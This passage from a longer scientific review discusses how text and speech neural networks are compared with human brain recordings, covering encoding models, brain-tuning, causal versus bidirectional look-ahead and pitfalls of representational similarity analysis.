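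When recordings have fine time resolution, researchers usually fit a separate regression at each lag around a word's onset, as in the podcast and conversation studies. In doing so, they assume that the brain reaches a comparable state at the same delay after every onset, regardless of the word's length or predictability. Dou, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic modeling of EEG responses to natural speech reveals earlier processing* that listeners process predictable words earlier, which makes this assumption doubtful.

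Results from before a word's onset are also hard to interpret. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, word vectors predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the words began. Listeners anticipate words, but neighbouring words in a story are also related, so the vector for "yard" could partly predict the response to the earlier word "across".

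A third method is to repeat each word's vector for as long as the word lasts. *Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?* (2023) compared GPT-2 with wav2vec 2.0, which produces a new vector about every 20 milliseconds, and repeated GPT-2's vectors to match that rate. This method treats the listener as having identified each word the moment it begins.

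All of these methods take their timing from the audio. Even when the network receives only text, the regression also uses information about when words start, how closely they follow one another and, in some cases, how long they last.

### Why text models predict auditory cortex

Text models predict activity in early auditory cortex, a region that responds to sound and should not depend on spelling. To find out why, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, used fMRI data from six people who had read and listened to the same stories. They fitted encoding models on about two hours of data and tested them on ten minutes, comparing three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) with two speech models (wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper). They divided each voxel's score by an estimate of how well other people's responses could predict that voxel's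 activity, then averaged the results over models and layers.

The researchers next removed simple features from the activations and fitted the encoding models again. These features included the number of letters and words in each volume, the phonemes it contained and the frequency content of the sound. Let W be the table of a layer's activations and F the table of a feature's values, each with one row per fMRI volume. A ridge regression finds the weights θ with which F best predicts W, and the researchers keep the remainder:

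R = W − Fθ

Suppose a unit's activation is twice the number of letters in the volume plus something unrelated to letters. The regression estimates the factor of two, and the subtraction leaves the unrelated part. Information about letters could remain in a non-linear form, but the encoding model is also linear, so it could make little use of that information.

The results for listening were as follows.

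| Region | Text models | Speech models |
|---|---|---|
| Early auditory | Very high score, almost entirely due to simple textual features | Extremely high score, part of which survives the removal of any feature |
| Late language | Very high score, most of which survives | High score, though lower than for text models, which falls to chance |

Of the textual features, the number of letters mattered most for the text models. This number tends to rise with the amount of speech. A volume recorded while someone says "The bark echoed across the yard" corresponds to 26 letters and about 20 phonemes, while a volume recorded mostly during a pause corresponds to few of either. Auditory cortex responds more when there is more speech, so anything that tracks the number of letters will predict its activity to some extent.

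Conversely, speech models predicted activity in early visual cortex while people read. Oota and colleagues attribute this to the same correlations between text and sound, although a considerable part of the score remained after textual features were removed.

The late language regions include the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, and the inferior frontal gyrus. Removing phonological features from wav2vec 2.0 lowered its score in these regions by 80 to 100 per cent, whereas removing the number-of-letters feature from BERT lowered its score by at most 20 per cent. Giving the speech models up to 64 seconds of audio at a time instead of two made no difference. Oota and colleagues conclude that speech models lack the semantic information these regions represent.

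This conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and with six participants the two-sided version can reach the 5 per cent level only if all six results point the same way, so a small remaining score could easily go undetected. The phonological features also correlate with the number of letters, phonemes and words (between 0.62 and 0.70). Short words are often grammatical ones such as "the", so removing features that track word length may also remove some information about grammar. Removing pairs of neighbouring phonemes also affected a text model, cutting BERT's score in late language regions by 20 to 40 per cent. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of model differ in training data and objective as well as in input.

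A text model may predict some activity in auditory regions because it captures meaning, not only because letters correspond to sounds. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* (Orepić, Truccolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that expectations about meaning affect how the superior temporal gyrus processes speech sounds. Oota and colleagues' results suggest that any such effect in early auditory cortex is small, but fMRI would miss most changes in timing.

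### What wav2vec 2.0 and GPT-2 predict in common

A text model and a speech model that both predict an electrode's response may predict the same part of it or different parts. The 2023 comparison of GPT-2 and wav2vec 2.0 examined this with recordings from 16 people who listened to 599 separate sentences. Of 4,388 electrodes on the cortex, 822 responded to speech. The researchers fitted encoding models to the previous 400 milliseconds of activations, using each network's best layer for each electrode.

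Wav2vec 2.0 predicted the responses better than GPT-2 did across the cortex. In auditory cortex, the two networks' predictions shared nearly 50 per cent of their variance (a correlation of about 0.7). The overlap with predictions from a plain spectrogram was smaller.

The researchers used canonical correlation analysis to isolate what the networks had in common. This method finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first 50 pairs captured most of what both networks predicted in the brain. With these shared components removed, the speech model, wav2vec 2.0, still predicted some brain activity in these data, but the text model, GPT-2, predicted very little.

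The researchers then compared the shared part with three kinds of information: the spectrogram, word vectors that ignore context, and context. To measure context, they took a middle layer of GPT-2 and subtracted whatever its first layer could predict. The contextual part of the shared information predicted brain activity about as well as all the shared information did, and significantly better than the spectrogram part or the word-vector part.

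This is hard to reconcile with Oota and colleagues' finding that wav2vec 2.0 predicts little in late language regions beyond what simple speech features predict. The discrepancy may be partly due to location, since the responsive electrodes were mostly in the STG, the sensorimotor cortex and the supramarginal gyrus, a parietal area next to the angular gyrus. The definition of context may also contribute. It covers everything in GPT-2's middle layer that cannot be linearly predicted from the first layer, which could include a word's position in the sentence. Some STG sites respond mainly when speech begins, and both networks could predict such a response from word position alone, without representing what the sentence means.

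### Models that take in both sound and text

With Whisper, researchers can compare sound and text within one network. Its decoder, which writes the transcript, uses both the audio encoder's output and the text so far. The conversation study took three sets of activations for every word: acoustic ones from the encoder's input layer, speech ones from its top layer, and language ones from the decoder. To keep sound out of the language activations, the researchers cut the connection from the encoder and gave the decoder the written conversation.

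Electrodes recorded brain activity in four epilepsy patients around the clock while they talked with family, friends and hospital staff. The recordings cover about 50 hours of listening and 50 hours of speaking, with some 520,000 words in all. The researchers fitted encoding models to 644 electrodes in the left hemisphere and tested them on held-out conversations. While the patients listened, the acoustic activations significantly predicted activity at 46 electrodes, the speech activations at 186 and the language activations at 135. The speech activations predicted activity better in the superior temporal gyrus and sensorimotor areas, and the language activations in the inferior frontal gyrus and angular gyrus.

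The acoustic activations covered only the first 200 milliseconds of each word, while the speech activations could also draw on the rest of a 30-second window. The difference between their counts, 46 and 186, reflects this extra context as well as processing. The low acoustic count therefore does not show that these areas respond only weakly to sound.

The researchers also reconnected the encoder, so that the decoder received the sound along with the transcript. The decoder's activations then predicted brain activity better, both while patients listened and while they spoke. The gain appeared at most electrodes in the STG and sensorimotor areas, and also in the inferior frontal gyrus. This is the most direct measure of what a transcript loses, because the network and the words stay the same and only the sound is added. It doesn't show whether the gain comes from prosody, timing or finer acoustic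 detail.

*Intracranial EEG reveals multiplexed encoding of auditory, speech, and language embeddings* (Kazemian, Parvizi and colleagues, 2025) compared separate models on the same recordings. Five patients heard 30 minutes of audiobook excerpts, each played twice so the researchers could estimate a noise ceiling. The models ranged from a simulation of the cochlea, through a network that recognises words from sound (CochDNN), to Whisper, GPT-2 and Llama-3. Whisper's encoder behaved partly like an auditory model and partly like a language model, while its decoder had a time course closer to that of the language models.

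To separate the contributions of CochDNN and Llama-3, Kazemian and colleagues fitted encoding models with each network alone and with both together. The variance that only network A explains is

unique(A) = r²(A and B together) − r²(B alone)

Suppose CochDNN alone explains 6 per cent of an electrode's variance, Llama-3 alone explains 5 per cent, and the two together explain 9 per cent. CochDNN's unique share is then 4 per cent, Llama-3's is 3 per cent, and 2 per cent is shared. In the actual data, each network explained variance that the other did not, and did so at different times relative to word onset. Both explained the most variance in the temporal lobe, often at the same sites.

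Llama-3 thus explained some brain activity that CochDNN did not, whereas GPT-2 had added almost nothing to wav2vec 2.0. Llama-3 is a stronger model than GPT-2, and it came closer to the noise ceiling in the moments before a word began. But the choice of speech model probably matters as much. CochDNN learned to recognise words, which requires little knowledge of the surrounding sentence, while wav2vec 2.0 learned to fill in masked speech from its context. A text model's unique contribution will look larger when the speech model it is compared with uses less context.

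### Training speech models on brain data

If speech models lack the semantic information that late language regions represent, brain recordings might supply it. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2025), researchers continued to train speech models on fMRI data from people listening to stories, a method they call brain-tuning. The tuned models were better at predicting new recordings from semantic regions and relied less on low-level features.

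In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) examined the effect of brain-tuning on each layer of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They tuned a separate copy of each network for each of eight people, using 25 stories, and tested encoding models on two other stories. Before tuning, the upper-middle layers matched late language regions best, and the last layers did no better than the first. After tuning, the match with these regions kept rising towards the last layers. The match with primary auditory cortex changed little, apart from a slight drop in the later layers.

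Moussa and Toneva interpret this as a clearer progression from sound to meaning. However, they probed the layers with four tasks, none of which directly tests meaning: recovering the sound's spectral features, identifying phonemes, recognising spoken commands and classifying sentences by phonetic type. The tuned networks improved mainly on phonemes and sentence types, so the last layers gained linguistic information, but not necessarily semantic information.

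In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), the same researchers tuned each network on three people at once. Alignment rose by up to 50 per cent, and the tuned networks needed only a fifth as much fMRI data to predict a new person's responses as well as the original networks did. The tuned features therefore reflect something listeners share.

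Brain-tuning sometimes helps early regions more than late ones. When Vaidya and colleagues tested their fMRI-tuned WavLM on intracranial recordings, the gains were larger in auditory cortex than in the superior temporal gyrus or the inferior frontal gyrus. Tuning therefore probably does more than add information about meaning.

A high score also means something different for a brain-tuned network, because that network was trained to match the brain. When an untuned network matches the brain, its training on speech or text alone has produced features that the brain also has. Tests of a tuned network on new stories and new people rule out memorisation, but they cannot show that the network would have found these features without brain data.

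### Abstraction as a common cause

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, propose an explanation for why text and speech models both match brain activity, and why their middle layers usually match it best. On their account, networks first build abstract features of their input, which resemble brain activity, and later narrow these down to the output they have to produce.

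Cheng and colleagues use intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary, as a sign of abstraction. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube occupies three dimensions, but two numbers specify any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. A layer with thousands of units can likewise have a much lower intrinsic dimension. They estimated it from 10,000 random snippets of text or speech, unrelated to the stories in the brain recordings.

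One study tested six text models and three speech models using encoding models of fMRI and intracranial data. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension generally predicted brain activity better, but this relationship was much stronger in the text models.

| Recording | Text models | Speech models |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Intracranial | 0.83 | 0.29 |

These are Spearman correlations between a layer's intrinsic dimension and its score. One speech model, the smaller WavLM, showed no significant relationship. Cheng and colleagues found that this model's scores came mostly from low-level similarity to auditory cortex. The account also fails for voxels near primary auditory cortex, whose activity does not follow the abstract features of the middle layers.

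In the text models, next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer, whereas the match with the brain peaked 40 to 70 per cent of the way through the network. This counts against the rival explanation that the match arises directly from both networks and brains predicting upcoming words. Prediction could still play an indirect role, since learning to predict words shaped these networks' middle layers.

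Many properties of a network could peak in the middle layers, so a correlation across layers is weak evidence by itself. Cheng and colleagues added two stronger tests. They followed one text model, Pythia, through training and found that the peaks in intrinsic dimension and brain prediction settled at almost the same layer. They also fine-tuned the smaller WavLM on fMRI data, which raised its intrinsic dimension and the amount of semantic information it contained.

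High dimension alone does not explain the match with brain activity. When Cheng and colleagues gave each word random features of increasing dimension, the correlation with fMRI data levelled off at about 0.04, while trained layers of lower dimension exceeded 0.1. They therefore regard intrinsic dimension as a symptom of abstraction rather than the cause of the match. Intrinsic dimension also gives only the number of features, so the claim that the features concern meaning rests on separate tests of what each layer encodes.

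### Regions that respond alike to reading and listening

If abstract features produce the match, a transcript may be an adequate input for regions that respond to a sentence's meaning whether it is heard or read. In *A cross-modal investigation of the neural substrates for ongoing cognition*, nine people listened to a story and nine others read it at about the same speed. Activity in auditory cortex along the superior temporal gyrus (STG) tracked the story consistently only in the listeners, and activity in visual cortex did so only in the readers. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, the temporal pole and the superior temporal sulcus, a groove below the STG, tracked the story in both groups.

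Encoding models support this more specifically. *Convergence of Modality Invariance and Attention Selectivity in the Cortical Semantic Circuit* describes models trained on brain responses to speech or text and examined across the two. Models using semantic features showed semantic representations common to both in regions around the fold above the temporal lobe, but models using phonemic features did not. In *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening*, Chen, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that the brain also represents faster- and slower-changing information in language in much the same way during reading and listening.

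A text model is a reasonable choice for late language regions, and at present often a better one than a speech model. In Oota and colleagues' data, text models scored higher in these regions whether people read or listened, and most of their score remained after simple features were removed. Removing those features also largely eliminated the difference between reading and listening.

Reading and listening produce some shared brain responses, but these are not identical. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus tracked the story during both, yet this is also one of the regions where the conversation study found that Whisper's language activations predicted brain activity better when the decoder received the sound.

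## Is a network that hears only the past a better model of the auditory stream?

Giving a network the recording instead of a transcript makes its input more like a listener's, but these networks are often bidirectional, which lets them use words the listener has not yet heard. Keshishian and colleagues consider such networks biologically implausible, so they chose a causal transducer.

No brain can use sound that has not reached the ear, but a network that does use later sound could in principle still produce brain-like activity. An alignment score measures only how well the network's activity corresponds to a recording, not how the network produced it. Whether causal networks match the brain better is therefore an empirical question, and few studies have tested it.

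### Look-ahead, memory and sound

Three properties make the transducer seem more like a listener than most networks. It is causal, meaning that it never uses later input. It is recurrent, so it has to compress past input into an internal state of fixed size. And its input is sound. Descriptions of the network tend not to separate these properties. In Fadelli's article, Mesgarani contrasts the causal transducer with the transformers in large language models, but GPT-style transformers are causal too. GPT-2 lacks the other two properties, recurrence and sound input.

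| Network | Uses later input | How it keeps earlier input | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal transducer | No | Compressed state | Sound |
| Bidirectional transducer | Yes | Compressed state | Sound |
| HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 | Usually | Stored copy | Sound |
| GPT-2, Llama | No | Stored copy | Text |
| Mamba | No | Compressed state | Text |
| BERT, RoBERTa | Yes | Stored copy | Text |

The stored copy in a transformer is large. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it can use when processing any later token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and lists of 1,600 numbers, so it keeps 48 × 2 × 1,600 = 153,600 numbers per token. After 1,000 tokens it has stored about 154 million numbers, and those for the first token are as exact as those for the last. A recurrent layer's state does not grow with the number of tokens, so new input has to blend with the old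 or replace it.

Raugel and colleagues consider memory buffers of this size implausible in a brain and presume that a recurrent state is closer to what the brain does. Mamba has such a state, and its temporal score kept improving modestly at very long contexts, so a single state can evidently carry a long context. They leave open how well such a state would hold a meaningless sequence such as a phone number, which people find hard to remember. Ordinary transformers also had high temporal scores, so recurrence does not seem necessary for successive layers to match successive brain responses.

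A text model is also causal only over words, not over time. It receives each word whole, so its vector for "bark" already reflects sounds that the listener has yet to hear when the word begins. Desbordes, Piron and colleagues (2026) removed this look-ahead in *Are predictable words processed earlier?*. Using Llama models and the same three-person MEG recordings as Raugel and colleagues, they computed each word's activations twice, once with the word included and once from the preceding text alone. Deeper layers matched later brain activity in both cases, so this order doesn't depend on the model receiving the whole word before the listener has heard it.

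### A causal network without a rival

Keshishian and colleagues compared only one network, a causal transducer, with the brain. Their only baseline was a plain spectrogram, and outperforming it doesn't show whether access to future sound affects the match. To show that causality improved the match, they would have had to score a non-causal network on the same electrodes.

Keshishian and colleagues used bidirectional transducers only to study the effect of the training language. They chose them partly because bidirectional networks transcribe better and have layers that lag the sound by more consistent amounts. Causality is thus a premise of the study's design, not a finding. The researchers call for tests of other biologically plausible speech recognisers to separate results specific to this architecture from those that hold generally.

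Bidirectional speech models predict auditory cortex well. Li and colleagues showed this for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 using encoding models and intracranial recordings. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) used regression on fMRI data from 412 people listening to audiobooks, and wav2vec 2.0 predicted activity in nearly all cortical areas, most accurately in the primary and secondary auditory cortices. In *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025), the best predictors of auditory cortex included EnCodecMAE, BEATs and Dasheng, which learn by filling in masked stretches of sound using the audio before and after them.

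These results show that a network with look-ahead can achieve a high alignment score, though a causal version of the same network might have scored higher. Training data can also make a large difference. A version of EnCodecMAE trained only on clean speech matched the brain considerably less well than one trained only on music, so comparing a causal network with a bidirectional one means little unless both were trained on the same data.

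Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022), in *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, held the training data constant by comparing four self-supervised networks trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks. They used encoding models of fMRI data from six people who had heard more than five hours of stories. One of the networks, APC, is a three-layer recurrent network that learns to predict upcoming sound from past sound. APC has all three of the transducer's listener-like properties, but HuBERT, another of the four, still predicted auditory cortex better.

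HuBERT had no look-ahead in this comparison, however, because the researchers used a 64-second sliding window that moved in 10-millisecond steps and always ended at the current moment. HuBERT was therefore causal in use, although it was trained with access to both past and future sound. Its memory was also very unlike a listener's, since it reprocessed the last 64 seconds of sound at every step. Its advantage over APC could come from this long window, its twelve transformer layers or its different training goal. And fMRI could hardly have detected an effect of a few hundred milliseconds of look-ahead.

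### Lower temporal scores for bidirectional models

The most direct evidence for causal models comes from Raugel and colleagues, who compared their causal language models with three bidirectional networks: the text models BERT and RoBERTa and the speech model wav2vec 2.0. In their regression, the bidirectional networks had alignment scores comparable to those of the causal models, but their temporal scores were much lower and not statistically significant.

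With nine layers, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and all three scores were below that. The nine main causal models all scored 0.85 or more. But a non-significant score does not show that a model's layers have no temporal order. If the layers were independent, a temporal score of 0.60 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.90, and would differ from GPT-2 XL's 0.85 by about one standard error.

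Size could explain much of the gap. The main causal models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, whereas BERT has 110 or 340 million, depending on the version. Linear interpolation on log size between the temporal scores of the smallest and largest Pythia models (0.44 and 0.96) gives 0.60 for a causal model with 110 million parameters and 0.69 for one with 340 million. The real curve flattens towards the top, so the actual scores would probably be somewhat higher. Even so, a causal model as small as BERT might miss significance or only just reach it. It would be fairer to compare BERT with the Pythia models nearest to it in size than with models ten or more times larger.

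The models' training goals also differ. GPT-style models learn to predict the next word, so their deepest layers have to carry information about a word that the listener will hear a few hundred milliseconds later. Those layers might match later brain activity for that reason alone. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in a missing word at its own position, so their deep layers don't have to carry information about the next word. Raugel and colleagues tested one kind of prediction by sorting words by how predictable they were. The temporal score was 0.92 for the most predictable quarter and 0.83 for the least predictable, with no significant difference in the layers' timing. The predictability of the current word therefore made little difference, but this does not rule out that deep layers match later brain activity because they carry information about the next word.

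For wav2vec 2.0, the change of input adds another complication. Linguistic information in self-supervised speech models tends to be richest in the upper-middle layers and poorer in the last ones. Because the temporal score is a linear correlation, a network scores lower if its layers become more abstract and then less so. Suppose nine successive layers match the brain best at 100, 150, 200, 250, 300, 350, 300, 250 and 200 milliseconds, and the more abstract layers match later, as one would hope. The temporal score would still be only 0.58.

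It is also uncertain how much upcoming text BERT and RoBERTa had. Raugel and colleagues give the usual context length as 50 words but don't specify whether any came after the current word. If all came before it, the low scores would reflect how the models learned rather than what they could use during the test. The result is a good reason to investigate causality further, but can't yet be attributed to it.

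### Readers can look ahead

A comparison of text models on fMRI data also favours the causal ones. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) used eight causal and eight bidirectional language models to fit encoding models to the fMRI responses of six people who read 243 sentences. The best causal model, OPT-2.7B, had a correlation of 0.65 after division by a noise ceiling of 0.32, compared with 0.46 for the best bidirectional models, BERT-large and DistilBERT. The undivided correlations would be about 0.21 and 0.15.

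Parra attributes the advantage to the causal models' word-by-word processing, which is closer to how people take in language. But the causal models were again larger, with a median of about 1 billion parameters against 170 million, and OPT-2.7B was the largest of all. Size cannot fully explain the advantage, since DistilBERT matched BERT-large with a fifth of its parameters. The two groups also had different training goals, and Parra summarised their sentences differently, using the average over all of a sentence's tokens for the causal models and the vector of a single special token at the start for the bidirectional ones. An average retains something of every word, while the special token contains only what the network learned to collect there.

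Even without these problems, the experiment could not test the plausibility argument. Participants read each sentence on a screen, so their eyes could move ahead and back. The fMRI data also had only one response for each whole sentence. By the time that response peaked, the participant had usually read the last word, so there was no later input to exclude.

### The same network with different context

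Differences in size and training can confound any comparison between networks. de Heer Kloots, Parvizi and Gwilliams (2025), in *The role of context in neural representational alignment*, avoided this by keeping each network fixed and changing only the words around the target word. They used RSA on intracranial recordings of seven people listening to audiobook excerpts. They selected the 47 electrodes, out of 1,082, with the strongest activity in the 400 milliseconds after a word began.

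Wav2vec 2.0 received the audio and RoBERTa the transcript. Each processed a word on its own, with 5, 10 or 20 preceding words, or with 5 or 10 words on either side. Some conditions therefore have the same amount of context arranged differently, such as ten words before the target and five on either side. For each condition, the researchers averaged a layer's activations over the word and built an RDM from the cosine distances between words. They then correlated it with the brain's RDM at 241 moments from 600 milliseconds before the word's onset to 1,800 after.

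Both networks were more similar to the brain when they received context of any kind than when they received isolated words. The type of context generally mattered more than the amount. Surrounding context gave a better match with the brain than preceding context for wav2vec 2.0, but not for RoBERTa. It also raised RoBERTa's intrinsic dimension, but not wav2vec 2.0's. The better match for wav2vec 2.0 suggests that access to later words does not always make a network less like a listener.

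The lower score with only preceding context could reflect how the networks were trained and not any similarity between look-ahead and listening. Both were trained bidirectionally, so an input that breaks off at the target word is unfamiliar to them. A network trained causally would have learned to make the most of the past. The correlations were also small, a few hundredths at most, and came from few electrodes.

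The timing of the brain data matters even more. The podcast used by Goldstein and colleagues runs at 2.8 words per second, so a listener hears about five more words in the 1,800 milliseconds after a word begins. By the later part of each recording, the listener therefore has the same information as a network that uses the five following words. If the advantage of surrounding context appears only at these late moments, it is compatible with a brain that uses only what it has already heard. De Heer Kloots and colleagues plan to examine how the effect of context develops over time.

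### When some look-ahead suits a late response

This objection applies more widely, because a brain response always comes after the sound that causes it. In *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, MEG activity showed which category listeners had assigned to a sound between /ba/ and /da/ only from 165 milliseconds onwards, and earlier reports put such effects between 110 and 175 milliseconds. More sound arrives during that delay, and the brain can use it.

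Later information evidently changes how people perceive an earlier sound. In an example given by Medical Xpress (2018), a sound halfway between /k/ and /g/ is heard as "k" if it turns out to begin "kiss" and as "g" if it turns out to begin "gift". *Postdictive processing in spoken word recognition* (Gwilliams, 2018) cites behavioural studies going back to 1981 that found this effect.

To find the neural mechanism, Gwilliams, Linzen and colleagues, in *In spoken word recognition the future predicts the past*, recorded MEG while people listened to words whose first phoneme was ambiguous to varying degrees and became clear only later in the word. Primary auditory cortex was sensitive to the ambiguity 50 milliseconds after the word began. Auditory cortex retained fine acoustic detail about the first sound, and this detail reappeared in its activity when later phonemes arrived. In parallel, the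 brain settled on one phoneme category over about 450 milliseconds. Gwilliams and colleagues later found something similar in continuous stories, where the brain kept phonetic features for longer while the word was still uncertain.

The brain's final interpretation of a sound at time t thus depends on sound from after t, although the brain is strictly causal. A causal network can also revise an earlier guess if its state retains enough detail. A bidirectional network instead puts the revised interpretation at the position of the original sound. Researchers who compare the two networks have to account for this difference in where the revised interpretation appears.

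Take a network with 200 milliseconds of look-ahead and a brain response that comes 200 milliseconds late. The encoding model of Keshishian and colleagues predicts the response at time t from the network's activations at t − δ, where δ is the delay. If the network looks ahead by a, those activations depend on sound up to

t − δ + a

If the brain's response delay δ and the network's look-ahead a are both 200 milliseconds, the model predicts the response at 1,000 milliseconds from the activations labelled 800. Those activations depend on sound up to 1,000 milliseconds, so the prediction uses no sound from after the response. If δ were only 100 milliseconds, the model would use the activations labelled 900, which depend on sound up to 1,100 milliseconds, including some the listener had not yet heard.

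In general, the look-ahead a must be no greater than the delay δ. Strictly, one should first subtract from δ the time that sound takes to reach the cortex. If that takes 50 milliseconds, the response at 1,000 milliseconds can reflect sound only up to 950, and a network matched at a delay of 200 should look ahead by no more than 150.

If a network looks 200 milliseconds ahead, shifting its time labels 200 milliseconds later makes it a causal network with a delayed output. The activations stay the same. An encoding model that fits the delay δ will therefore give both versions the same score, apart from effects at the edges of the recording, with fitted delays that differ by 200 milliseconds. A short look-ahead is thus not implausible in itself. The output of a causal network can also lag behind the sound. A causal speech recogniser, for example, can delay outputting a letter until it has received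 more sound.

A single delay cannot correct for unlimited look-ahead. When HuBERT receives a three-second sentence in one piece, its activations for the first word can draw on almost three seconds of later sound, while those for the last word can draw on hardly any. This look-ahead may still barely lower an encoding model's score, because the regression can give low weights to the parts of the activations that reflect sound the listener has not yet heard. Basic RSA cannot adjust these weights, so it should be more sensitive to implausible look-ahead. The reverse regression of Raugel and colleagues also has to account for everything in the activations, including the parts that depend on later sound.

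Listeners also anticipate upcoming words. When Desbordes and colleagues left the current word out of the model's input, the match with the brain separated into two periods, one around the start of the word and a slower one about 500 milliseconds later. In the early period, the order of the layers was clearer for predictable words. A person who expects "yard" after "echoed across the" may already be in a state similar to that of a network that has received the word. Giving a network later words could therefore approximate a listener's predictions, but only when those predictions are correct. Natural stories contain many predictable words, so they may make it hard to distinguish predicting a word from receiving it early.

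### Two networks that differ only in look-ahead

The literature lacks an experiment that takes two networks, identical except for look-ahead, and scores them at each moment on the same brain recordings. Keshishian and colleagues came close, since they had both a causal and a bidirectional transducer for English. Fitting the bidirectional one to the recordings from their 291 electrodes would have been a useful first step. The comparison would not have isolated look-ahead perfectly, because a bidirectional recurrent layer is two layers reading in opposite directions, with about twice as many parameters unless its designers make it narrower.

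A transformer allows a cleaner comparison. A mask determines which moments each position can attend to, so engineers can change the look-ahead without changing the number of parameters. They could train a series of networks on the same speech to produce the same transcripts, with a look-ahead of 0, 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds or the whole utterance. However, look-ahead accumulates over layers. If each of twelve layers can attend one 20-millisecond step ahead, the top layer can draw on sound 240 milliseconds ahead and the first layer only 20. Depth would then be confounded with look-ahead, which would make any study of the order of layers harder to interpret. Engineers can avoid this accumulation by dividing the sound into short blocks and letting every layer attend only as far as the end of the current block.

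Researchers would need to train several copies of each version from different starting values, because a difference between two single networks could be due to chance. The networks with more look-ahead would probably transcribe better, so researchers should also compare the versions at points in training where they make equally many errors. The brain recordings would have to be intracranial or MEG, and researchers would have to score the networks at a range of delays.

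If having no look-ahead in itself makes a network more brain-like, the causal version should score highest at its best delay. If the brain merely waits before it interprets a sound, the version with 200 milliseconds of look-ahead should do as well or better, and its best delay should be about 200 milliseconds longer. A version with access to the whole utterance should do worst at short delays, where its activations contain the most information that the listener hasn't heard yet.

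The sharpest test would use words that begin with an ambiguous sound. Researchers could join one recording of a sound between /k/ and /g/ to the endings of "kiss" and "gift". Until the endings diverge, the listener hears the same thing, so the cross-validated distance between the two brain responses should average zero. The distance should be exactly zero in the causal network, and above zero from the first moment in a network that has access to the whole word. After the endings diverge, the causal network may still fail to match the brain. If its later states no longer contain the detail of the first sound, it cannot reproduce the reactivation that Gwilliams and colleagues found in auditory cortex, even though it processes the sound in the order it arrives.

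## When do different representations get a high similarity score?

The joined recordings of "kiss" and "gift" would be informative because networks with and without look-ahead have to produce different distances for them. Few studies choose their stimuli this way. In ordinary pictures or sentences, many properties vary together, and RSA compares only distances. If two properties place the same stimuli close together and the same ones far apart, systems that use different properties of the two will have much the same RDM.

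### Sorting by shape and sorting by texture

Suppose one system represents each picture by how elongated the object is, and another by how rough its surface is. The values below are invented.

| Picture | Shape system (elongation) | Texture system (roughness) |
|---|---|---|
| Marble | 1 | 0 |
| Plum | 2 | 2 |
| Pine cone | 6 | 7 |
| Branch | 9 | 8 |

The distance between two pictures is the difference between their values. The distances in the shape and texture systems, respectively, are 1 and 2 for marble–plum, 5 and 7 for marble–cone, 8 and 8 for marble–branch, 4 and 5 for plum–cone, 7 and 6 for plum–branch, and 3 and 1 for cone–branch. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.89, although neither system has any information about the feature the other uses.

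Replacing the picture of the plum with one of a walnut (elongation 2, roughness 7) and the picture of the pine cone with one of a banana (elongation 7, roughness 2) lowers the correlation to −0.14, even though both systems work exactly as before.

An encoding model has the same weakness. Elongation and roughness have a correlation of 0.97 across the first four pictures, so a regression could predict the texture system's responses almost perfectly from the shape system's. Testing on held-out pictures would not reveal the problem if shape and texture were also correlated in those pictures. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, found an example in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain and behavioural data. A substantial part of the score for predicting the inferior temporal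 cortex, a late visual region, came from the pictures' backgrounds rather than the objects.

### Networks that rely on a single pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, deliberately built pairs of systems like the shape and texture sorters. They call texture in such a case a second-order confound, because it predicts the categories and also reproduces the distances between them. A high score between systems that use different features is a "mimic effect", and a change in the score when the stimuli change is a "modulation effect".

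Their simplest demonstration uses points on a plane. One system's similarities depend on the straight-line distance between two points, and the other's depend on the angle between them from the origin. When two clusters of 50 points are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), the centres are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart. Both systems separate the clusters, and their geometries correlate strongly. When the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation is low.

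The researchers then trained copies of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One copy learned from the ordinary photographs. For the others, they added a single pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended on the category. These copies classified the marked photographs perfectly and the unmarked ones at close to chance, so they had learned to rely on the pixel.

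The RSA score depended on the positions of the pixels. In one condition, the researchers adjusted the ten positions until the distances between them correlated at more than 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between categories. On marked photographs, the pixel network's RSA score with the ordinary network then came close to the noise ceiling. When the two sets of distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the scores were much lower. The high scores therefore cannot be explained by the pixel networks having kept the ordinary features, since the position of the pixel would then have mattered little.

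Two further experiments compared such networks with brain recordings from animals and people who had seen only the unmarked pictures. The test statistics are from the supplement to a version of the preprint called *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*.

| | Macaque recordings | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 3,200, in 8 categories | 910, in 6 categories (92 for testing) |
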